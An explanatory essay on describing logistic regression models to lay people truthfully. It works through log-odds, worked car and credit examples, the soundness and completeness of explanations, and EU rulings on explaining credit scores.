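# Can a logistic regression be explained to lay people simply and truthfully?

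## How a logistic regression reaches a prediction

Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a patient has a disease. It takes a handful of facts about a case, multiplies each by a fixed number, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The lecture notes *Logistic Regression* credit the method to the statistician David Cox, who published on it in 1958. Traditional credit scorecards use linear or logistic regression, according to Experian's *The ML divide in credit risk* (2025), and researchers in medicine and the social sciences routinely use logistic regression.

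The arithmetic can be done on a pocket calculator. Almost all the difficulty in explaining these models comes from one step, converting the total into a probability.

### The weighted sum

A *feature* is one of the facts about a case that the model takes as input, such as income or blood glucose. A *coefficient* is the fixed number by which the model multiplies a feature. One further number, the *intercept*, belongs to no feature and goes into the total for every case. The total is the *weighted sum*:

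weighted sum = intercept + (coefficient 1 × feature 1) + (coefficient 2 × feature 2) + …

A computer calculates the coefficients from past cases with recorded outcomes. It searches for the values that make those outcomes as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. The model then uses the same coefficients for every new case.

In a *linear* regression, which is a simpler model, the weighted sum is itself the prediction. Suppose such a model predicts the price of a used car in euros, and its coefficient for horsepower is 60. Each extra horsepower then adds 60 euros to the predicted price, whether the car is cheap or expensive.

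Yes-or-no outcomes don't fit this scheme as well. One could write "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1 and run a linear regression. Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* that most software will produce coefficients, but that the result is not a probability. A straight line eventually goes above 1 in one direction and below 0 in the other, so it can give values such as 1.3, which can't be probabilities.

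### Odds, log-odds and the S-shaped curve

The solution is to let the weighted sum represent a quantity that, unlike a probability, can take any value. This takes two steps.

The first step converts probability to *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* uses the example of an event with a probability of 0.8. The probability that it does not happen is 0.2, so the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, or four to one. Odds have no upper limit but can't go below 0, and they are lopsided because everything less likely than not has odds between 0 and 1.

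Taking the natural logarithm of the odds fixes both problems. The result is the *log-odds*, which many textbooks call the logit. Odds of four to one become 1.39, odds of one to four become −1.39, and even odds become 0. A textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University arrives at the same place by elimination. The logarithm of a probability has no limit in one direction only, whereas a weighted sum has none in either, and the log-odds are the easiest repair. Setting the weighted sum equal to the log-odds can't produce an impossible value. (It can still produce a wrong one, as the chapter points out.)

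That gives the whole model. Writing *p* for the probability and *z* for the weighted sum:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *z*

Anyone who wants the probability runs this backwards, with e as the constant 2.718…:

*p* = e^*z* / (1 + e^*z*)

which is the same as 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). On a graph this *logistic function* is a stretched S, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. A few values show the shape:

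| Log-odds (the weighted sum) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |

A coefficient in a logistic regression adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which hardly anyone uses in daily life. How much this changes the probability, which is what people care about, depends on the starting point. Going from 0 to 2 on the log-odds scale raises the probability by 38 percentage points, but going from 2 to 4 raises it by only 10.

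### One car, worked through

Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models*, printed every number in a small model that classes cars as acceptable or unacceptable. They built the model to test programs that write short reasons for a prediction. The data come from a public dataset that describes each car by six features. The model classed 199 of the 208 test cars correctly (95.67%).

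The model treats all six features as categories rather than quantities. Each possible value ("high price", "four seats") has its own coefficient, which the model multiplies by 1 if the car has that value and by 0 if it doesn't. In practice, this means picking one number from each row. Bold type marks the values of the car that Maruf and colleagues use as their example.

| Feature | Values and their coefficients |
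|---|---|
| Buying price | low 0.94; medium 0.62; **high −0.45**; very high −1.11 |
| Maintenance cost | low 0.68; medium 0.58; **high −0.29**; very high −0.97 |
| Number of doors | five 0.25; **four 0.19**; three 0.10; two −0.54 |
| Seating capacity | **four 1.48**; more than four 1.28; two −2.76 |
| Luggage boot | **big 0.43**; medium 0.19; small −0.63 |
| Safety rating | high 1.64; **medium 0.94**; low −2.58 |
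| Intercept | −1.67 |

The sum for this car is:

−1.67 − 0.45 − 0.29 + 0.19 + 1.48 + 0.43 + 0.94 = 0.63

The log-odds that the car is acceptable are 0.63. The odds are e^0.63, about 1.88, or a little under two to one. The probability is 1.88 / 2.88, about 65%.

The weighted sum of 0.63 resembles the probability of 65% only by coincidence. The best car the table allows (cheap to buy and run, five doors, four seats, big boot, high safety) has a weighted sum of 3.75, and the worst has −10.26. Neither sum can be a probability, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The logistic function turns the first into about 98% and the second into roughly 1 in 29,000.

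Every car has some price and some number of seats, so the sum always includes six coefficients as well as the intercept. The intercept alone is therefore never a real car's score, though it is easy to misread as the score of a basic car without extras. Maruf and colleagues convert it into a probability, 0.158, for a hypothetical car whose feature values are all "absent or unknown".

In other models, the intercept can describe a possible case. Molnar prints a model of cervical cancer risk with an intercept of −2.91, which is the log-odds for a woman who doesn't smoke, uses neither hormonal contraceptives nor an intrauterine device, has never been pregnant and has no diagnosed sexually transmitted disease. All her features are 0, and her probability of cancer is about 5%. The model also includes true quantities, such as the number of pregnancies. Each pregnancy adds 0.04 to the log-odds, so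 two add 0.08. A smoker with two pregnancies and one diagnosed sexually transmitted disease, but otherwise the same, has log-odds of −2.91 + 0.26 + 0.08 + 0.82 = −1.75, or a probability of about 15%.

In the car model, the coefficients in each row of the table sum to zero, apart from a rounding error of 0.01 for the boot. Each coefficient therefore measures how far a value lies above or below the average for its feature, and the intercept, −1.67, is the average log-odds over all the cars the table can describe. This meaning of the intercept depends on the rows summing to zero. Adding 1 to all four price coefficients and subtracting 1 from the intercept would change the intercept to −2.67 but leave every car's prediction the same.

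The 65% does not mean that 65 out of every 100 cars like this one turned out acceptable, because the original dataset has only one car of this description, with one label. The table allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 different cars, and the dataset has one entry for each.

The model also doesn't reflect how common acceptable cars were in that dataset, where 1,210 of the 1,728 cars, or 70%, were unacceptable. Maruf and colleagues wanted an even split, so they removed 692 unacceptable cars at random and kept 518 of each kind. Removing only unacceptable cars raises the predicted probability of acceptability for every car. The standard correction subtracts the logarithm of 1,210 / 518, about 0.85, from the intercept. This would lower the sample car's log-odds from 0.63 to −0.22, and its probability of being acceptable to about 45%.

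### From a probability to a decision

To turn a probability into a yes or no, somebody has to choose a *threshold*, the probability at which the answer switches from no to yes. The usual choice is 0.5, as in the lecture slides of LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The chapter from Carnegie Mellon University explains that this threshold produces the fewest wrong classifications if the probabilities are correct. A probability of 0.5 is the same as log-odds of 0, so one can skip the S-shaped curve and just check whether the weighted sum is positive or negative. The sample car has a positive sum, so it counts as acceptable. After the correction for the discarded cars, it would count as unacceptable, even though its features are the same.

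Organisations often have reasons to put the threshold elsewhere. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system to sort jobseekers by their prospects. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the system in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, using official documents. The documents describe logistic regressions built like the car model. They have one coefficient for each value of age group, education, gender and so on, add up the coefficients that apply to a jobseeker, and put the sum through the logistic function. Two thresholds then determined how much support the jobseeker got. Jobseekers with a probability of 66% or more of finding at least three months' work within seven months went into a group that would get less help, on the assumption that they would manage alone. Those with a probability of 25% or less of finding six months' work within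 two years went to an outside institution. The group in between had priority for the training budget.

The sample car, at 65%, would have been turned away if the threshold had been 66%. Allhutter and colleagues make the same complaint about the Austrian system, where a single percentage point could decide whether someone got full support. They also found two accounts of where the thresholds came from. The developers' first paper described a purely statistical rule for choosing them. According to a later statement, the thresholds were meant to steer errors into the middle group, so that fewer people would lose help by mistake. The second account describes a choice about whom to protect. Nobody could read that choice off the coefficients, but an honest explanation of a decision may have to mention it.

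### Who needs the explanation

The AMS expected its caseworkers to tell each jobseeker which factors had counted most in the classification. They would have had to explain this in short appointments, for a model whose published version subtracted 0.14 from a person's score for being a woman. The AMS deleted the system in 2020 after the data protection authority intervened. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that a court found no breach of data protection law on 1 September 2025, but by then the head of the AMS did not want to revive the system. He said in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression.

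People who apply for credit have a legal right to an explanation. In another Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company behind the score must explain to customers like her, in a way they can understand, which of their data went into the decision and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, so a lender who printed the logistic formula and its coefficients on the refusal letter would presumably not meet this requirement. The right comes from data protection law, so it doesn't depend on whether a logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's separate AI Act, which ECB Banking Supervision still considered unclear in late 2025. Patients are in a similar position when a doctor quotes them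 a risk from a model like Molnar's, because they have to decide what to do about a number that came from a sum of log-odds.

Researchers nevertheless tend to call logistic regression "interpretable", and it meets their own definitions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), distinguishes three levels of transparency. At the highest level, a person can think through the whole model unaided. At the next, a person can understand each part separately. At the lowest, mathematical analysis can establish how the model behaves. A logistic regression reaches the highest level if its features are few and readable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add that it may still need further explanation for non-experts, mainly in pictures.

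Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, argue that calling even linear regression, the easier case, "intrinsically interpretable" is inaccurate and often misleading, because a model that a practitioner reads with ease can be almost a black box to everyone else. Maruf and colleagues quote a definition in which such models are interpretable "by a Machine Learning expert or a statistician". Even when teaching statistics students, UCLA calls the coefficients "somewhat tricky" to interpret, and LMU calls them "difficult to comprehend" in its slides. Experiments can show how well people without that training understand the coefficients.

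The question is whether a few plain sentences can tell a lay person how a logistic regression reached its result without saying anything false about the model. Because people can misread a true sentence, the question is also whether they come away with true beliefs about the model.

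## What it means for an explanation to be true to the model

An explanation can fall short of the truth about a model by containing something false or by leaving something out. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the two with terms borrowed from formal logic. *Soundness* ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each part of an explanation describes the system truthfully. *Completeness* ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation covers all of the system.

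An explanation is not sound if it describes a program that adds up weights as if it followed a few if-then rules, and it is not complete if it mentions only some of the factors the program uses. The word *faithful* covers both soundness and completeness.

It is easy to explain a logistic regression completely and accurately by printing its formula. For the car model, this takes 21 coefficients, the intercept, the logistic function and the threshold. For a single car's result, only six of the coefficients are needed. But most people can't do much with the formula, so somebody has to put it into sentences, any of which can be false.

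### Checking a sentence against the formula

Kulesza and colleagues treat soundness as a matter of degree, but we can hold a single sentence about a logistic regression to a stricter standard. The model is a fixed formula, so we can state which cases the sentence is about (its *scope*) and work out whether it holds for each of them. The sentence is sound if it holds for every case in its scope, and false otherwise.

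The sentence "With a small boot, the model would class the car as unacceptable" is true of the sample car from the previous section. That car has a big boot and a weighted sum of 0.63. Swapping the big boot for a small one replaces +0.43 with −0.63, which lowers the sum to −0.43, and the model classes a car with a negative sum as unacceptable.

Whether the sentence is also true of "cars like this one" depends on which features have to stay the same. If only the number of doors may vary, there are four such cars. The sentence is true of all four, since their sums with a small boot run from −0.37 for five doors to −1.16 for two. It is a little misleading for the two-door car, which is unacceptable even with the big boot, with a sum of −0.10. If the price may vary as well, the sentence is false. At a medium price, the model accepts the sample car with either boot, as its sum is 1.70 with a big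 one and 0.64 with a small one.

That exception also makes the sentence false of cars in general. A lender's letter to a refused applicant can likewise be about this applicant, applicants like this one, or everyone, and its meaning can easily shift from one to another without any change in the wording.

Some short sentences are exactly true even when they cover every possible car. "The model classes every two-seater as unacceptable" is true of all 576 two-seaters that the table of coefficients allows. The best of them, cheap and safe with five doors and a big boot, has a sum of 3.75 − 1.48 − 2.76 = −0.49, which gives a probability of 38%. The model also classes every car with a low safety rating as unacceptable, since the best possible sum for those cars is −0.47. The coefficients for two seats and low safety are so negative that nothing else can make up for them. Both results depend on the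 threshold of 50%, and a threshold of 35% would make the best two-seater acceptable.

A writer can also make a sentence true by weakening it. "A car has a better chance with a big boot than with a small one" is true of every car if its other features stay the same, because the S-shaped curve always rises. But this sentence leaves out how much better the chance is and whether the boot would change the decision.

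### Three things that are easily confused with soundness

A statement can be true of the model but wrong about the world. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The county was introducing a risk score from 1 to 20, based on a regression with 461 features. The researchers built a screen that listed a case's features, each with a red bar if it raised the score or a blue bar if it lowered it. One participant noticed that missing dates of birth for two parents had produced a large blue bar, "which I can't imagine is protective".

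The participant was probably right about families, but the blue bar is still sound if the model has learned to subtract something for a missing date of birth, perhaps because of the way people fill in the records. Zytek and colleagues use *accuracy* for how well an explanation carries over to new cases in the world, and *fidelity* for how well it describes the model. They found that their users mostly wanted accuracy, that is, information about the case in front of them. Similarly, "The model gives this car a 65% chance" is sound, even though the figure is too high for the original dataset because of the discarded cars.

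Soundness also differs from *plausibility*, which Rizzo and colleagues define as how well an explanation fits the user's understanding of how the model works. The blue bar isn't plausible, though it may be sound. "The model rejects cars with a very high price" is plausible but false, because the model accepts a very expensive car that is otherwise the best in the table, with a sum of 1.70. Rizzo and colleagues worry most about this kind of mistake, because a convincing but unfaithful explanation can deceive people about how a model behaves. They have no doubt that a linear model's coefficients are a faithful guide to which features count most, provided that all the features are on a common scale.

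The third confusion is with a numerical score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction of any classifier by building a small linear model around it. LIME first makes many altered copies of the case by removing some of its features at random. It then runs the original model on every copy and fits a linear model, with a limited number of features, to the results. Copies that resemble the original case count for more. The measure of unfaithfulness is

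error = sum over all copies of: closeness × (model's output − explanation's output)²

so an explanation has high fidelity if this total is small. LIME picks the explanation that does best on this error and on a penalty for complexity taken together.

A small total error is desirable, but it doesn't make an explanation sound. The total can be small even if the explanation is slightly wrong about every copy, or badly wrong about a few distant ones. This can happen with a logistic regression because LIME normally uses a straight line to approximate the probability, which follows a curve.

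The tangent to the curve at the sample car rises about 23 percentage points per unit of log-odds. Going from four doors to five adds 0.06 to the log-odds, so the tangent predicts a gain of 1.36 points, and the true gain is 1.35. Going from four seats to two subtracts 4.24, which gives a probability of −31% on the tangent, while the model gives 2.6%. The claim that two seats would lower this car's probability by 96 percentage points is therefore false, however well the tangent fits small changes. LIME would fit a somewhat different line, but no straight line can follow the whole curve.

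### What happened when people read sound and unsound explanations

Kulesza and colleagues studied how much the two qualities matter to readers. They recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science. Each person named five musical artists and got a playlist of up to eight songs, along with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why the participant thought the program had recommended it.

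The program, which wasn't a linear model, drew on the listening habits of about 200,000 people, found the 15 whose taste was closest to the participant's list, and collected other artists they listened to. Then 100 decision trees, which are flow charts of questions about features such as tempo and loudness, voted on the individual songs.

The most sound explanations described this vote and showed four of the trees. For medium soundness, the researchers trained a single tree to imitate all 100 and explained that tree instead. For low soundness, they did the same with a tree that used only one feature. They varied completeness separately, by showing 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners and by including or leaving out the program's certainty and a chart of the whole process.

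To measure understanding, Kulesza and colleagues counted each person's correct statements about the program, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Soundness | Completeness | People | Scores for understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | Three of the four best scores; the best of all was 8.4 |
| Low | High | 4 | Second-highest average |
| Medium | Medium | 5 | Mostly among the lowest |
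| High | Low | 4 | Among the worst |

More complete explanations seem to have helped people identify which features the program used. People given highly complete explanations named 5.5 of these features on average, compared with 4.3 for the others, and they named fewer features that the program didn't use (4.6 compared with 6.3). The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to do best.

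Soundness without completeness didn't help. People given the most sound explanations focused much of their attention on the trees and looked at the overall chart only about half as often as people given the least sound ones. They also expressed doubts and gaps in their knowledge roughly twice as often as everyone else.

But the least sound explanations lost people's trust, and the three lowest trust ratings all came from the group that saw them. One participant in that group couldn't understand why the explanation kept going back to loudness and never mentioned energy "or like, anything else". The participant was right to be suspicious, because the real program did use other features.

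The participants still couldn't say what was wrong. Kulesza and colleagues asked them separately whether the explanations were accurate (sound) and whether they included everything important (complete), and the two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Even the people whose explanations were highly complete but the least sound rated them as slightly more sound than complete. If this is typical, lay readers can't check an explanation for soundness, and somebody with access to the formula has to do it for them.

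With four or five people in each group, one unusual person could have changed the order of the table, and Kulesza and colleagues call the study qualitative. The scoring may also have favoured complete explanations, since people who had seen more of the process had more to describe correctly. The low-soundness explanations were stand-ins for a program that nobody could have described briefly, whereas a logistic regression with six features doesn't need one.

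The researchers advised giving up soundness before completeness if the audience finds a full explanation too much trouble. That may be reasonable for a music recommender, where a wrong belief about loudness does little harm, but it would be strange advice for a lender.

In a 2015 follow-up, Kulesza and several of the same researchers used a model closer to logistic regression, a text classifier that adds up word weights on a logarithmic scale. People could read about the weights and correct them, an approach the researchers named explanatory debugging. These people understood the classifier better than those who used a version without explanations. That is encouraging for additive models, but because the study compared an explanation with no explanation, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from soundness.

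### Does simplicity have to cost truth?

Many people who work on explanations assume that a simple one must be partly untrue. Ribeiro and colleagues write of a "fidelity-interpretability trade-off", and their paper contains most of what one needs to set the argument out:

1. Lay readers can take in only a short explanation.
2. A short explanation can't describe everything that a model does.
3. An explanation that doesn't describe everything the model does is not completely faithful.
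4. Therefore, no explanation that lay readers can take in is completely faithful.

Ribeiro and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, it is unreasonable to expect a user to understand it, even if the user can inspect every weight. This is hard to deny, but how much a user can take in depends on the circumstances. The people who did best in Kulesza's study had the longest explanations, but they also had up to two hours and a researcher sitting with them. An Austrian jobseeker in a short appointment would not have had that much time or a researcher present.

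The second premise is true only of some models. It holds for the child-welfare model, which has 461 features. It is doubtful for the car model, because a patient person could read the whole table in a few minutes, and it might be false for a smaller model.

The third premise is close to a remark by Ribeiro and colleagues, who say that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. But "faithful" can mean complete or true, and an explanation that leaves things out can be less complete without containing anything false. "The model classes every two-seater as unacceptable" leaves out the price, the doors, the boot and everything else about the model, yet it is true of every two-seater. To show that simple explanations have to contain falsehoods, one would also need the premise that leaving something out makes the rest untrue, which is not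 generally the case.

Zytek and colleagues simplified their screen in several ways without making the explanation less sound. The model had one feature for a child's age in years and others for age groups, and their bars could seem to contradict each other. The researchers added the related contributions together and showed the total as one bar. Users also disliked entries such as "child has siblings: false", so the researchers changed the wording to "child does not have siblings". Neither change alters the arithmetic. The researchers also cut the default list to the ten features that contributed most, with a button for seeing the rest. The default list is therefore less complete, but each of its ten bars is as true as before.

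A good objection to this is that readers draw conclusions from what an explanation leaves out. Suppose a bank writes, "Your low income counted against you." Even if that is sound, the applicant may conclude that nothing else counted and that a pay rise would change the decision. The short lists of reasons that American lenders must send to people they turn down carry the same risk. If most readers draw this conclusion, an incomplete explanation will leave them with a false belief as reliably as an unsound one.

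Kulesza's participants give mixed evidence on whether people assume that anything an explanation leaves out doesn't matter. Some did settle on a single feature as the whole reason for a song, even though their sheet showed others. But all 17 also assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, despite having a complete list of its inputs. One woman had read the list several times when she asked whether the computer took account of the lyrics. When the list left something out, these people assumed the program considered whatever they would have considered themselves.

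Kulesza and colleagues asked people whether the explanations included every important detail, on a scale from 0 ("never") to 21 ("always"). The average answer was 13 overall and 18 among those who received the most complete and sound explanations.

The obvious remedy is to say whether anything else counted. A bank can add "Four other facts about you also counted" or "Nothing else about you made a difference", whichever is true. That sentence can be checked like any other, so the reader no longer has to guess. It makes the explanation longer, though, and a careless reader may still remember only the income. For a logistic regression, then, the trade-off is mainly between brevity and completeness. Soundness is harder to keep when the writer also wants to make a strong claim that covers everybody, as with the small boot.

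### Explaining the evidence instead of the model

The explanations discussed so far describe a model. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) focus instead on people who use predictions to make decisions, and who can't make much use of them without some way to justify their trust. On this view, these people need the evidence for a prediction, not an account of how the model works.

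This fits what the social workers in Colorado wanted. They had to decide about a child, and a true statement about a peculiar coefficient doesn't help with that. Similarly, a doctor with a patient's risk score can weigh "the patient smokes and has had an earlier infection" against everything else she knows, without caring how a formula combined the two facts.

For a logistic regression, the two kinds of explanation often coincide, because the features that contributed most are also the evidence on which the prediction rests. They differ when the model has learned something odd or objectionable. A person writing a justification would naturally leave out the missing dates of birth, because they are poor evidence about a child's safety, and this would make the prediction seem better founded than it is. In the Austrian jobseeker model, a justification might have cited a woman's education and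 last job without telling her that the formula also subtracted 0.14 because she was a woman.

So the choice depends on what the reader has to do. Evidence about the case may be enough for someone deciding whether to believe a prediction, at least if the model is good. Someone who wants to challenge a decision has to know how the model used her data.

### What European law requires

EU data protection law is concerned with people who want to challenge a decision. The Austrian phone customer from the previous section received a short explanation of her credit score that anyone could understand. Dun & Bradstreet, the company that produced the score, told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting".

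The score that the company sent her showed very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy, according to the EU's highest court, the CJEU, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The Viennese court that referred the case saw clear indications that the company's information was "contrary to the facts".

An expert for the Viennese court had listed what the company ought to disclose, including the personal data used in the score, the mathematical formula, the value the customer received for each factor, and the intervals within which different people receive the same value. For a model built like the car model, this would amount to the full table of coefficients with the customer's own entries marked. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer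 could check the information.

The CJEU instead required soundness. It held that the customer has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It did not require strict completeness, since it ruled that neither the bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the relevant information, even if the procedure is complicated. If the "equal weighting" result really did differ from the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference too.

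The judgment mentions that it might be good enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. An example is "With a small boot, the model would class the car as unacceptable." Such an explanation can be short and exactly true if it covers only a single case.

Under the ruling, a company that argues that the information contains trade secrets has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This at least gives the formula to somebody who could compare it with the explanation.

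It isn't clear from the judgment what kind of model Dun & Bradstreet used. The judges didn't have to write the explanation, and they assumed that a concise and truthful one is possible. That assumption is fair for a logistic regression with a few features, but with several hundred it is much less clear which information would count as "relevant".

Later rulings have both limited and strengthened the right. The law firm Reed Smith reports that on 19 March 2026 the same court allowed companies to refuse even a person's first request for access to their personal data as abusive. The case concerned a man who asked for his data thirteen days after subscribing to a newsletter. It has little to do with credit scores, but the right to an explanation is part of the same article of the law.

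Germany's top civil court then took up four cases about SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, wrote that the court would decide on 21 October 2026 whether, and how far, SCHUFA must tell people how their scores come about. On 23 October, Rijo (2026) reported in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the bureau had lost its blanket defence that its scoring method is a trade secret. SCHUFA has to explain how it weighs each type of data, and a court in Dresden must hear the four cases again. If a score comes from a logistic regression, the weight of each type of data is a coefficient that someone will have to put into words.

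## Putting one coefficient into words

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example on which we can test the usual sentences about a coefficient. A model predicts the risk of a bad outcome, such as a loan default, and anyone with a risk of 50% or more counts as high-risk. Alice's risk is 10% and Bob's is 25%. One feature has a coefficient of 1.61, and both want to know what would happen if their value for it rose by one unit while everything else stayed the same.

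The odds ratio for this feature is e^1.61, or about 5. Alice starts at a probability of 10%, so her odds are 0.1 / 0.9, about 0.111. Multiplying by five gives odds of 0.556, which is a probability of 0.556 / 1.556, or 35.7%. The same steps take Bob from 25% to 62.5%. Alice stays low-risk and Bob becomes high-risk, although both received the same information about the model. Dervovic and colleagues use the example to argue for straightening the S-shaped curve.

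The same coefficient has very different results for people with other starting risks:

| Risk before | Risk after one more unit | Increase in percentage points | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 10% (Alice) | 35.7% | 25.7 | 3.6 |
| 25% (Bob) | 62.5% | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 7.8 | 1.1 |

### Scores and odds

"One more unit adds 1.61 to your score" is true for everyone, provided that "score" means the weighted sum. It will confuse a reader who takes the score for a probability, because a risk of 10% can't go up by 1.61. The sentence becomes quite useful once readers also know their own score and the cut-off. Suppose Alice's weighted sum is −2.20, Bob's is −1.10, and anyone at 0 or above counts as high-risk. Adding 1.61 leaves Alice below the cut-off at −0.59 and puts Bob above it at 0.51. Converting these sums to probabilities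 is laborious, as Dervovic and colleagues say, but Alice doesn't need to do it if she only wants to know whether she will count as high-risk.

"One more unit multiplies your odds by five" is also true of everyone. But the word "odds" is a problem, because in everyday English it often just means the chance of something. Even in a textbook chapter for people who fit these models, *Logistic regression*, Gelman and Hill (2007) find odds somewhat difficult to understand and odds ratios "even more obscure". The sentence also leaves out Bob's starting point, so he can't tell from it that he is about to cross the threshold.

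### "Five times as likely"

One more unit makes a default 3.6 times as likely for Alice and 2.5 times as likely for Bob. It multiplies the odds by five, but dropping the unfamiliar word "odds" and writing "One more unit makes a default five times as likely" would be false. For Bob it would even be impossible, because his probability starts at 25%, and five times that is 125%.

The number that belongs in this sentence is the *risk ratio*, which is the probability after the change divided by the probability before it. *A review of risk concepts and models*, which deals with predicting strokes, includes a formula for getting from one ratio to the other:

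risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 + (odds ratio − 1) × starting risk)

For Alice this is 5 / 1.4, or 3.6, and for Bob it is 5 / 2, or 2.5. At a starting risk of 1% it is 5 / 1.04, or 4.8, so "five times as likely" is nearly right for rare outcomes.

Researchers tend to treat an odds ratio as a safe substitute for a risk ratio if the outcome affects no more than 10% of people, according to *Improved Risk Ratio Approximation by Complementary Log-Log Models* (2025). This rule of thumb can mislead when the odds ratio is large. The formula's denominator is the factor by which the odds ratio exceeds the risk ratio. At a starting risk of 10%, an odds ratio of 1.5 is too high by a factor of 1.05, which hardly matters, but an odds ratio of 5 is too high by a factor of 1.4. Alice's starting risk is exactly 10%, so "five times" overstates how much her risk rises.

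The difference can be large in real studies too. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* (2019) discusses a trial in which 73.8% of people with a fever got tested for malaria if the test was subsidised, compared with 51% if it wasn't. The odds ratio is 2.7, but the subsidy made testing only 1.45 times as likely. Odds ratios below 1 exaggerate reductions. In another study from the same article, 78% of patients without a rapid test used antibiotics. The odds ratio for the test was 0.50, which means it halved the odds of antibiotic use, but it made use only 18% less likely.

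Even correct risk ratios need some care, because the feature matters more for Alice than for Bob when measured as a ratio (3.6 versus 2.5), but more for Bob when measured in percentage points (37.5 versus 25.7). Both comparisons are true of the model, so a writer who reports only one determines whether the reader concludes that the feature matters more for Alice or for Bob.

### Percentage points

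"One more unit adds up to 40 percentage points to your risk" comes from the *divide-by-four rule*. The S-shaped curve is steepest at a probability of 50%, where Gelman and Hill show that its slope is the coefficient divided by 4. Here that is 1.61 / 4, or about 0.40, so one more unit can't add more than 40 points to anyone's risk.

The upper limit of 40 points holds for everyone, but no one gains that much, because the curve is at its steepest only at a single point. The largest possible gain is 38.2 points, from 30.9% to 69.1%. Bob's gain is close to this, but a person starting at 1% gains less than 4 points, so "up to 40" could alarm them unnecessarily.

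The rule works best with small coefficients and probabilities near 50%. Gelman and Hill apply it to a model of the 1992 US presidential election, in which moving up one income category on a five-point scale adds 0.33 to the log-odds of preferring George Bush to Bill Clinton. Dividing by four gives a limit of 8 points, and the true difference between the second and third categories is also about 8. (They print a slope of 0.13 for the same curve, but their own formula gives 0.08, so even experts can get this arithmetic wrong.) The rule is useless with large coefficients. In the car model, the log-odds drop by 4.24 between four seats and two, which gives a limit of 106 points, although a probability can't change by more than 100.

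"One more unit adds 32 points on average" describes the *average marginal effect*, which is the average of how much the probability would change for each person in the dataset. If the dataset contained only Alice and Bob, this would be (25.7 + 37.5) / 2, or 31.6 points. The statement is true as an average, but neither person's probability would change by that amount.

In *Marginal Effects*, a guide for readers of the medical journal JAMA, Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski (2019) nevertheless consider marginal effects more intuitive than odds ratios or risk ratios. They recommend also giving the starting risk, because an increase of one percentage point may seem small if the risk is already 80% but large if it is 2%.

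Gelman and Hill calculate such an average for households in Bangladesh whose wells contained unsafe levels of arsenic. Their model predicts whether a household switched to a safe well from the distance to the nearest safe well, the arsenic level and years of education. On average, the probability of switching was 20 percentage points lower for households 100 metres from a safe well than for households right next to one. Their coefficients imply a drop from 51% to 29% for a household with arsenic at the safety limit and no schooling, but only from 93% to 85% for one with ten times as much arsenic and twelve years of schooling.

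They put the average into words as "20% less likely", which a lay reader would probably take to mean a fifth less likely. But for the first of those households, the drop from 51% to 29% means switching is over 40% less likely. Leaving out the word "points" can make a true sentence false, so the word is worth including even though it is inelegant.

An average also depends on which cases are in the dataset. In the car model, a small boot instead of a big one divides the sample car's odds of being acceptable by 2.9, with or without correcting the intercept for the discarded unacceptable cars. But its probability falls by 26 percentage points without the correction and by 23 with it. Norton and colleagues make an exception to their advice for studies with this sort of selection. When researchers choose how many people with and without a disease to include, the marginal effects from a simple logistic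 regression aren't meaningful, and the odds ratio is the right measure.

An explanation for one person doesn't need an average. "One more unit would take your predicted risk from 10% to 36%" is true of Alice, and she can understand it without knowing what odds are. It doesn't cover other people, which may not matter to her, or what further units would do. "Each extra unit adds 26 points" would be false even for Alice, because a second unit would take her from 36% to 74% and a third would take her to 93%.

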